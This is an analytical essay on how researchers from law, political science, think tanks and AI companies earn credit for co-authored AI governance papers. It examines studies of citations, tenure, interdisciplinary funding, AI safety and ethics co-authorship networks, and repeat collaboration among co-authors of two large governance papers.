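Law professors seldom make student helpers co-authors, as the acknowledgements in their articles show. In *Why law professors should co-author academic articles with law students*, Villasenor (2022) writes that he was surprised to discover this. He has a doctorate in engineering and posts in engineering and law at UCLA, and he started writing for law reviews in mid-career. In Scholastica's *The Underground Law Review*, the law professor Angela Kupenda recalls that her colleagues found it hard to understand why she would share authorship with students.

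A professor who already expects less credit for joint work has a reason not to add another author, and a student who hopes to teach law may have heard that hiring committees dislike joint articles. Writing alone is a custom, though, and some people ignore it. George and Guthrie mention research projects by law students at Northwestern University that became co-authored articles in leading journals.

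Computer science professors customarily list student researchers as authors, while law professors thank them in the acknowledgements. Suppose a law student and a machine learning student each spend three months on a joint audit paper, one reading court decisions and the other running experiments. If each professor follows their own field's custom, the machine learning student becomes first author and the law student gets a line in the acknowledgements. The group should agree on authorship before the work starts, because the law student is the person least able to raise it later.

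### More citations for law articles with several authors

If teams wrote better law articles, it would be hard to defend giving each author less credit for joint work. In *The Dominance of Teams in the Production of Legal Knowledge*, Cotropia and Petherbridge (2014) studied a random half of the articles that the top 100 American law reviews published between 1990 and 2010, 19,257 in all. Only about 12 per cent had more than one author. These received on average 1.19 times as many citations as solo articles, and teams also led among the most heavily cited articles.

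The comparison uses raw averages, so it cannot show that teamwork caused the extra citations. Articles that analyse new data, for example, have co-authors more often than other articles do. If every article with new data got 30 citations and every other article got 20, however many people wrote it, co-authorship would have no effect on citations. But if 60 per cent of joint articles and 20 per cent of solo articles contained new data, joint articles would still average 26 citations and solo articles 22. That ratio is 1.18, almost exactly the one in the study.

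Well-known scholars may also find partners more easily and get more citations anyway. Two authors know more people than one and can present the article at more workshops, so co-authorship can raise citations without improving the argument. Cotropia and Petherbridge address one alternative explanation, that co-authors cite themselves. Among the top 1 per cent of articles from the early 1990s, the gap between teams and solo authors was 64 citations, which is probably too large for self-citation to explain because few people write 64 later articles that cite the same earlier one.

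Their figures are less encouraging for larger groups. The ratio for pairs was 1.24, higher than for all teams, so articles with three or more authors must generally have done worse than pairs. If one team in five had been that large, those articles would have received about as many citations as solo ones. The advantage for pairs therefore can't be assumed to extend to a five-author audit paper. George and Guthrie report an earlier study of the Harvard, Stanford and Yale law reviews in which articles by three or more authors did much worse than solo ones, though there were very few of them.

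George and Guthrie themselves had reached the opposite conclusion about joint work in general. About 15 per cent of the articles in their sample had co-authors, but only 8.4 per cent of the articles on lists of the most cited did. The two percentages cover different years, because the sample starts in 1970 and one of the lists goes back to the nineteenth century. Cotropia and Petherbridge found that teams did better in every year from 1998 onwards, so joint work may do better now than it used to. Even if writing in a pair did cause 24 per cent more citations, that would not compensate a junior professor whose committee gives half credit for joint work.

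### The political scientist

Political scientists have less need to defend joint work. George and Guthrie report that in 2000, 48 per cent of articles in the *American Political Science Review* had more than one author, compared with 22 per cent in five leading law reviews. Co-authorship continued to grow among political scientists who study law and courts. Among 184 who won tenure at American universities with doctoral programmes, the more recent cohorts had co-authored half of their publications, compared with a quarter for earlier cohorts.

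A law professor who commented on Gulati's post recalled a scholar in another field criticising someone for never co-authoring. The scholar said it showed that the person's peers did not respect them enough to work with them. A record of solo papers that one department sees as a sign of independence could therefore count against the author in another.

The audit paper's venue may still need explaining, because political science departments are used to judging journals. But work in unfamiliar venues is common, and more than a third of the 184 scholars' publications appeared outside general political science journals, journals on courts and the journals of the discipline's organised sections. Their typical tenure file had nine publications, counting a book as three, so the paper would be a modest part of the case.

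Breadth carries some risk for social scientists. Among them, Zheng and colleagues found that a breadth score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5 per cent lower odds of a first job at a university in the top 5 per cent. This would reduce a 10 per cent chance of such a job to about 9 per cent. The disadvantage fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate, while those who moved to a distant field did slightly better with a broader record. A political scientist with several papers on AI audits might therefore do better to apply to schools of information or public policy as well. This is a guess about the reasons for the pattern, because the statistics do not cover individual applications.

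Research funding can also be harder to get. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council from 2010 to 2014. They measured how different each proposal's fields were and how evenly it drew on them. The further apart the fields, the lower the success rate, and according to Nature Asia this held regardless of the year, the main field or the number of fields. Proposals that join distant fields may also be harder to write well, so the result does not prove that assessors were unfair. Either way, a political scientist planning a follow-up to the audit paper would have to persuade assessors from several fields.

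Credit for joint work can also depend on the authors' gender. The economist Heather Sarsons and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (2021), compared tenure decisions for economists. Women were less likely to get tenure the more of their work was co-authored, even after allowing for the quality of the papers, while men were about equally likely to get it whether they wrote alone or with others. Alphabetical bylines don't show who did what, so tenure committees have to guess, and these results suggest that they guess in favour of men. The same could happen in political science or law, though the study covers only economists. Women in the data of Zheng and colleagues also had broader doctoral research than men, with average scores of 0.45 and 0.41, so any penalty for breadth falls on them more often.

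A clear contribution note would reduce the guessing about who did what. Washington's rule that candidates must document their share of joint work could also help, provided the committee believes what women write about their share.

### The think-tank researcher and policy citations

Think tanks seldom publish promotion criteria. Many depend on donors who want to see some effect on policy, so their managers have reason to value briefings, press coverage and invitations to advise officials. A paper with a law professor and a machine learning researcher among its authors helps get a meeting. Organising the co-authors is also a normal part of the job and may impress a manager more than the paper.

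Bucknall later became a chapter lead on the International AI Safety Report, the kind of role that can follow a joint paper. Nobody has published the reasons for his selection, but having coordinated a paper with 33 authors is an obvious qualification for leading a chapter.

Policy citations are a form of credit that is easier to count. Databases such as Overton collect documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks and match their references to academic publications. An author can then report how many policy documents cite a paper, and from which countries. Hu, Huang and Bu (2024), in *Interdisciplinary research attracts greater attention from policy documents*, examined policy citations of papers about COVID-19 and found that the more interdisciplinary papers attracted more of them. A pandemic raises medical, economic and legal questions at once, so officials had good reason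 to look for broad work. AI governance also raises questions across several fields, but no comparable emergency has made officials read so much research on it so quickly.

A count of policy citations can easily mislead. Databases that include think-tank reports may count a citation by the author's own colleagues as a policy citation, and a ministry's background paper may cite a study only to disagree with it. The count can also miss a paper's influence, because statutes and executive orders rarely have reference lists. No database could establish from President Biden's 2023 order, for example, whether its computing threshold came from *Frontier AI Regulation*. If a regulator adopted the audit paper's method without mentioning it, the think-tank researcher would need an email from an official to prove it.

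Such evidence now also has some value for the law professor. The University of Washington School of Law tells reviewers to consider influence on policy and communities as well as on other researchers. A regulator's use of the audit method could therefore strengthen a tenure file there, but the professor would still need the three articles.

### The company employee

AI companies do not generally publish what earns their staff a promotion. The audit paper probably helps the company's authors if it attracts good applicants, supports a product or convinces regulators that the company understands the subject. It may hurt them if it recommends a rule the company dislikes. If the employer's review weakens a paragraph, that also makes the paper worth less to the academic authors, who wanted a result their own fields would respect.

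A public paper may be worth more to an employee's career outside the company than within it. Much of the work at AI companies is confidential, but a future employer can read a joint paper. Co-authors can also describe the employee's work in a reference. Brundage led large joint papers at three successive employers, so his reputation as an organiser did not depend on any one employer. Only he and the people who hired him could say how much those papers helped him change jobs.

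## How often the two sides write together, and whether they do so again

Leahey found that interdisciplinary work reduces scientists' output less when they write with the same partners again. This gives technical and policy researchers who have finished one joint paper a reason to write another. It is hard to say how many do, because there seems to be no count of joint papers in AI governance, and therefore no count of repeat collaborations (second or later papers by the same pair). Two studies of related subjects come closest to providing these counts.

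### Who writes about society in AI research

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied which teams write about ethical values, such as fairness and privacy, or about public concerns, such as misinformation and climate change. They examined 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 in four arXiv sections: Artificial Intelligence, Computer Vision, Computational Linguistics, and Computers and Society.

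They classified each author by looking up the person's earlier publications in Semantic Scholar, a database that assigns each paper to an academic field. They sorted the fields into computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90 per cent of their earlier papers in one group got only that label, and everyone else got labels for their two most frequent groups. A team counted as computer science only if every member had that label alone.

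Suppose a machine learning researcher has published 17 papers in computer science and three in law. Only 85 per cent of her papers are in computer science, which is below the threshold for a single label, so she gets both. Any paper she writes then counts as interdisciplinary, even if she writes it alone. A political scientist writing alone also counts as a team with social scientists. The method identifies the backgrounds of a paper's authors, a looser test than whether people from different fields wrote it together.

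A program trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences then classified the sentences in the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. The definition of a societal sentence was broad enough to include a brief mention of political tweets as data.

| Type of team | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share of all societal sentences, 2024 | Average share of societal sentences in a paper |
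|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | 49.0% | 71.2% | 7.8% |
| With social scientists or humanists, but no natural or medical scientists | 25.7% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| All other mixed teams | 25.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% to 13.2% |

The shares in the last row are the remainder after subtracting the other two. Some of those teams included social scientists as well as natural or medical scientists, so the social scientists' share is higher than 3.8 per cent.

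A societal question was still the main one in 35 per cent of papers by teams with social scientists, against 8 per cent of papers by teams of only computer scientists. But teams with social scientists produced a shrinking share of all papers, while computer scientists increasingly took up societal questions on their own. Teams with social scientists lost 22 percentage points, and teams of only computer scientists gained almost exactly as much.

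Markus and colleagues write that interdisciplinary teams held steady at about 75 per cent of the total, but that figure must be the share of teams with only computer scientists, which means about one team in four was mixed. According to the caption of their own chart, computer scientists alone produced the majority of papers in every year, and the study's other numbers support this. If computer scientists alone had written a quarter of the papers, with 7.8 per cent societal sentences in each, and mixed teams had written the rest with at least 12.5 per cent, the computer scientists would have supplied at most about 17 per cent of all such sentences, assuming papers of similar length. They supplied 49 per cent at the start of the period and 71 per cent at the end. If they wrote three-quarters of the papers, the same calculation gives about 65 per cent, which is between those two figures.

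Social scientists may have kept taking part even as their teams' share of societal sentences fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent. If the total number of these sentences grew nearly sevenfold over the decade, which is plausible for AI papers on arXiv, their teams wrote as many in 2024 as in 2014. Markus and colleagues also suggest that some computational social scientists now have publication records that look like a computer scientist's. In the same way, a policy researcher would not be counted as a social scientist if the database classed their AI papers as computer science.

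The study also provides little evidence about law, because lawyers publish mainly in law reviews and on SSRN, and three of the most frequent societal topics in the sample were gender and race, language and translation, and medical imaging. Computer scientists evidently no longer need a partner from another field to raise a social question, but they may still need one to draft a licensing scheme.

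### AI safety and AI ethics as a stand-in

The largest study of who writes with whom is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They compared research on AI safety (keeping highly capable systems under control) with research on AI ethics (bias, accountability and the harms of existing systems). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 on either subject. In their network, two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

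A reported 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties join two people on the same side, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners without regard to the division. It is unclear, however, what the figure measures. By the published definition, an author is "pure" safety only if all their papers contain safety keywords and no ethics keywords, and the reverse holds for "pure" ethics. Just over half of the 4,564 authors are neither. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because it would have to both contain and exclude each side's keywords. The figure would therefore be 100 per cent if it counted only ties between pure authors.

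Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. These fit the overall figure of 83.1 per cent if, for every 100 ties within safety, there were 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so that 177 of every 213 ties were within one side. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have sorted authors into two sides by some looser rule, which they do not give, perhaps by which kind of keyword each author used more. Their statement that four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on one subject does not follow from their definitions.

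The study also uses the same papers to label authors and to identify who writes together. When two people write a safety paper together, both of their labels shift towards safety, so co-authors resemble each other partly because of how the study labels them. Labelling each author by the papers they wrote without that co-author would be fairer.

The study's other main finding is about bridge authors, researchers whose co-authors come from two groups that otherwise seldom write together. If a safety researcher has written with Lee, and Lee has written with an ethics researcher, the path between the safety and ethics researchers has two steps and runs through Lee. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers and checked how many ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people. They repeated this on two kinds of random network. In one,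 everyone kept their co-authors, but Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, everyone kept the same number of co-authors but got different ones.

| Share of safety–ethics shortest paths that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Co-authors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
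| The top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

In the shuffled network, which has no division between safety and ethics, 52.9 per cent of the paths still go through a few people. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some researchers have many co-authors. The division adds about five percentage points.

Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile because the share of paths through the top 1 per cent drops to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But those 100 presumably include the 46 people in question, and the share also drops to zero in both random networks. When Roytburg and Miller removed only 50 authors, the share was 13.2 per cent in the real network and 14.1 per cent in the shuffled one, a difference that chance could explain.

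The share of pairs within five steps of each other is better evidence of a divide. Among pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were that close, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels. This evidence is still mixed, because an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be within five steps of a given colleague in ethics (15.0 per cent) than of a given safety researcher.

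These data are an imperfect guide to how often technical and policy researchers write together, because safety and ethics each include both kinds of researcher. If a computer scientist who studies biased hiring software wrote a paper with a lawyer who studies discrimination, it would count as a tie within ethics. A paper by two computer scientists, one in safety and one in ethics, would count as a bridge even though it had no policy researcher. The keyword list also puts "AI governance" and "AI regulation" under ethics, even when the regulation is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The data leave out *Frontier AI Regulation* and the survey by Reuel and colleagues, because neither appeared at any of the twelve conferences.

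Papers on AI safety and AI ethics also rarely discuss each other's field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score more than 3,500 of these papers on how far they engage with the other field and how far they combine the two. They classed 95.4 per cent as "disengagement", which is a strong word for some of them, because a paper on bias in mortgage lending may have no reason to mention runaway AI. Only 59 papers set out the disagreements and also looked for common ground, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not measure who wrote the papers together, but they found that papers in both fields raise concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which are possible subjects for joint papers.

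### Four people on both bylines

The two main papers give a little direct evidence of repeat collaboration. Four of the 24 people who co-wrote the 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues also co-wrote the 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues: Markus Anderljung, Tim Fist, Sara Hooker and Robert Trager.

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 24 authors formed 24 × 23/2 = 276 pairs. The four who returned formed 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs, so about 2 per cent of the pairs from 2023 wrote together again in the survey. The share of people who returned is much higher, at one in six, because a pair recurs only if both its members return.

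Three of the six pairs combine technical and policy researchers. These are Hooker's pairs with Anderljung, Fist and Trager, as she is the only one of the four who is clearly a computer scientist. The 2023 paper had three computer scientists and 21 others, which makes 63 mixed pairs, and three of them, or about 5 per cent, recurred. If Fist counts as technical too, four of 80 mixed pairs recurred, which is also 5 per cent. This is higher than the figure for all pairs, but it depends almost entirely on Hooker, since none of the 63 would have recurred if she had declined the survey.

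Low figures like these are normal in AI research. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the 3,000 most prolific authors in each of five branches of AI and compared each person's co-authors in one five-year period with those in the next. They divided the number of co-authors who appeared in both periods by the number who appeared in either. The average never rose above 0.16, and in the early 2000s it was below 0.03. For someone with 20 co-authors in each period, 0.16 means that five or six of them were the same people. The measure also gives somewhat low scores to people who are gaining co-authors. If all ten of someone's old co-authors return but 30 new ones join them, the result is only 0.25.

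Anderljung had 23 co-authors on the proposal and 32 on the survey. Three of these 52 people worked on both papers, so his figure is 0.06. The comparison with Li and colleagues is rough, because his figure comes from two papers a year apart, while they used all of a person's papers at leading conferences over ten years. It still suggests that a low rate of repeat co-authorship doesn't need to be explained by lawyers and engineers failing to get on.

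The overlap could even be called large. If two organisers independently picked 24 and 33 names at random from a pool of *N* people, they would have 24 × 33/*N* names in common on average, which is about four for a pool of 200 and fewer than one for a pool of 1,000. Real organisers don't choose at random, and both papers had close ties to GovAI, where Anderljung and Trager worked in 2023 and where Bucknall did his share of the survey. Still, a handful of shared names is what one would expect if organisers kept recruiting from the same few hundred people.

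The four are also bridge authors between the two groups. Twenty people co-wrote only the proposal and 29 only the survey, which makes 580 pairs with one person from each. In a network built from these two papers alone, the people in each pair are two steps apart, linked only through Anderljung, Fist, Hooker or Trager. Counting paths this way can easily make a field look fragile, because it misses other links between the groups. For example, the 2023 paper thanks Ben Garfinkel, Lennart Heim and Irene Solaiman for their feedback, and all three co-wrote the survey.

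Two papers are too few to show how often such partnerships last. One more returning author would have raised the number of recurring pairs from six to ten (3.6 per cent of the 276 pairs), and one fewer would have cut it to three (1.1 per cent). The papers also had different organisers and purposes, and Reuel and Bucknall needed specialists in chips and cryptography who weren't needed for a licensing proposal. Someone missing from the second byline may have declined or never been asked. Many of the 276 pairs probably hardly worked together on the proposal itself.

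### What the same people wrote later

Some members of both groups have met again on other bylines. The table lists publications that at least two of them signed.

| Publication | Authors from the 2023 proposal | Authors from the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfare article on a new federal regulator (January 2024) | Anderljung, Korinek | Appeared before the survey |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) | Anderljung, Fist, Hooker, Trager | All 33 |
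| International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | None | Bengio, Casper, Garfinkel, Newman, South |
| *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) | Anderljung, Barnhart, Cass-Beggs, Trager | Anderljung, Bengio, Garfinkel, Trager |

The last of these, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), is a policy memo with 30 authors from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Trager's institution. Only Anderljung and Trager, both policy researchers, co-wrote the proposal, the survey and the memo. None of the three computer scientists from 2023 co-wrote the memo, but it still counts as a joint paper because Yoshua Bengio did. He had already written the survey with Anderljung, Garfinkel and Trager, so the memo repeats three collaborations between a computer scientist and people who work mainly on policy.

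Across the table, at least 12 of the 276 pairs from 2023, or about 4 per cent, wrote together again. For the survey, the figure is at least 17 of 528, or 3 per cent, counting the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, in which Bucknall joined Bengio and Casper. The Safety Report is weak evidence of renewed collaboration, because its contributors may have worked on separate sections and hardly spoken to one another. Some may also have agreed to take part before the survey came out.

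These totals are minimums. The two papers have 53 different authors, and a full count would need a complete publication list for each author up to late 2026. It would also need to include work from before 2023, since some pairs on the 2023 paper had already written together. Brundage and Avin, for example, had done so in 2018 and 2020, but in a count that starts in 2023 they would appear to be first-time co-authors.

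The people who appear on several papers are mostly those who organise them or work where others do. Each new project has its own specialists, most of whom take part once. An engineer who wants to write with policy researchers regularly may benefit more from knowing an organiser than from having co-authored a paper with many authors.

### Which partners write together again

Evidence on why co-authors write together again comes from other sciences. Mosallaie, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2025), in *Interpretable Link Prediction in AI-Driven Cancer Research*, studied a field in which programmers depend on doctors, much as technical researchers in AI governance depend on lawyers. Using 7,738 publications from 2000 to 2017, they trained models to predict whether pairs who had written together in a four-year period would do so again in the next three years. Given one pair that continued and one that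 stopped, the most accurate type of model identified the pair that continued about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers then examined which facts about a pair influenced the predictions.

Having written several papers together in small groups made a pair more likely to continue. The study measures this with a collaboration weight, which adds up all of a pair's joint papers and discounts each by its number of authors, *n*:

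weight = Σ 1/(*n* − 1)

A paper by two people adds 1 to their weight. The 2023 proposal, with 24 authors, added 1/23, or 0.04, to the weight of each of its 276 pairs. Anderljung and Trager share the proposal, the survey and the summit memo, so their weight is 1/23 + 1/32 + 1/29, or about 0.11. Anderljung and Korinek share only the proposal and their Lawfare article, but their weight is 1.04, nearly ten times as high. If the cancer results carry over, a short article by two people predicts whether they will write together again much better than several papers with long author lists.

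Pairs who worked on similar subjects were also more likely to keep writing together. Mosallaie and colleagues judged similarity by the words in the titles and abstracts of people's papers and took no account of their degrees. A law professor and a computer scientist who both write about memorised books would therefore count as similar, unlike a cryptographer and a scholar of competition law who met while working on a survey.

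Senior and productive pairs were more likely to stop writing together. Mosallaie and colleagues suggest that such people are more visible and so get more offers from new partners. If so, the well-known researchers whom organisers want on a large paper may be the least likely to write with the same co-authors again.

The results for shared co-authors are less clear. Having many of them raised the predicted chance that a pair would continue writing together. But in separate models predicting which pairs would stop, shared co-authors sometimes raised the chance of stopping and sometimes lowered it. A pair either continues or stops, so the two sets of models should mirror each other. Since they don't, the effect of shared co-authors is probably not reliable. None of these patterns shows a cause. Two people who like working together will write more papers in small groups and will also continue,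 whether or not group size itself has any effect.

Lasting research teams are mostly small and local. In *Team careers in science*, Chowdhary, Gallo and colleagues (2024) searched more than 200 million papers for groups whose members published together more often than chance would explain, and found 511,550. About 93 per cent of these groups had two to four members, and fewer than 1 per cent had seven or more. In 75.8 per cent of the groups, everyone was at the same university, and only 2.5 per cent spanned three or more universities.

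Large joint papers are almost the reverse of this pattern, since they bring together dozens of people from many institutions. The small teams of lawyers and computer scientists fit it better. Lemley and Liang, for example, wrote their 2023 paper on fair use in a group of six and their 2025 paper on memorised books in a group of nine. Those two papers give them a collaboration weight of 1/5 + 1/8, or 0.33, three times that of Anderljung and Trager after three papers.

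Chowdhary and colleagues also measured how many fields each team covered and how far its members' fields differed from one another. Teams tended to break up sooner if they covered few fields or if their members had little in common. The teams that lasted longest covered many fields and had members whose interests overlapped. In AI governance, that would describe a lawyer who reads machine learning papers and an engineer who reads statutes, more than two specialists who each know only their own subject.

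In the same study, lasting groups of three took on average 4.6 years to go from the first paper by any two members to the first by all three, and groups of four took 7.3 years. Only about 17 per cent of the trios began with a paper by all three members. Large joint papers on AI governance go back only to 2018, so it is too early to expect many lasting teams of four, even if the collaborations are going well. A group that hopes to stay together might reasonably start with two people and add others as the work requires.

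These figures cover only teams that lasted, so they do not show how many first collaborations lead to a second. On average, the teams' papers from the first half of their time together had more impact than those from the second. Chowdhary and colleagues also cite research in which people who had never worked together produced more original and more multidisciplinary papers. An organiser who always invites the same authors may get a draft sooner but learn less from it.
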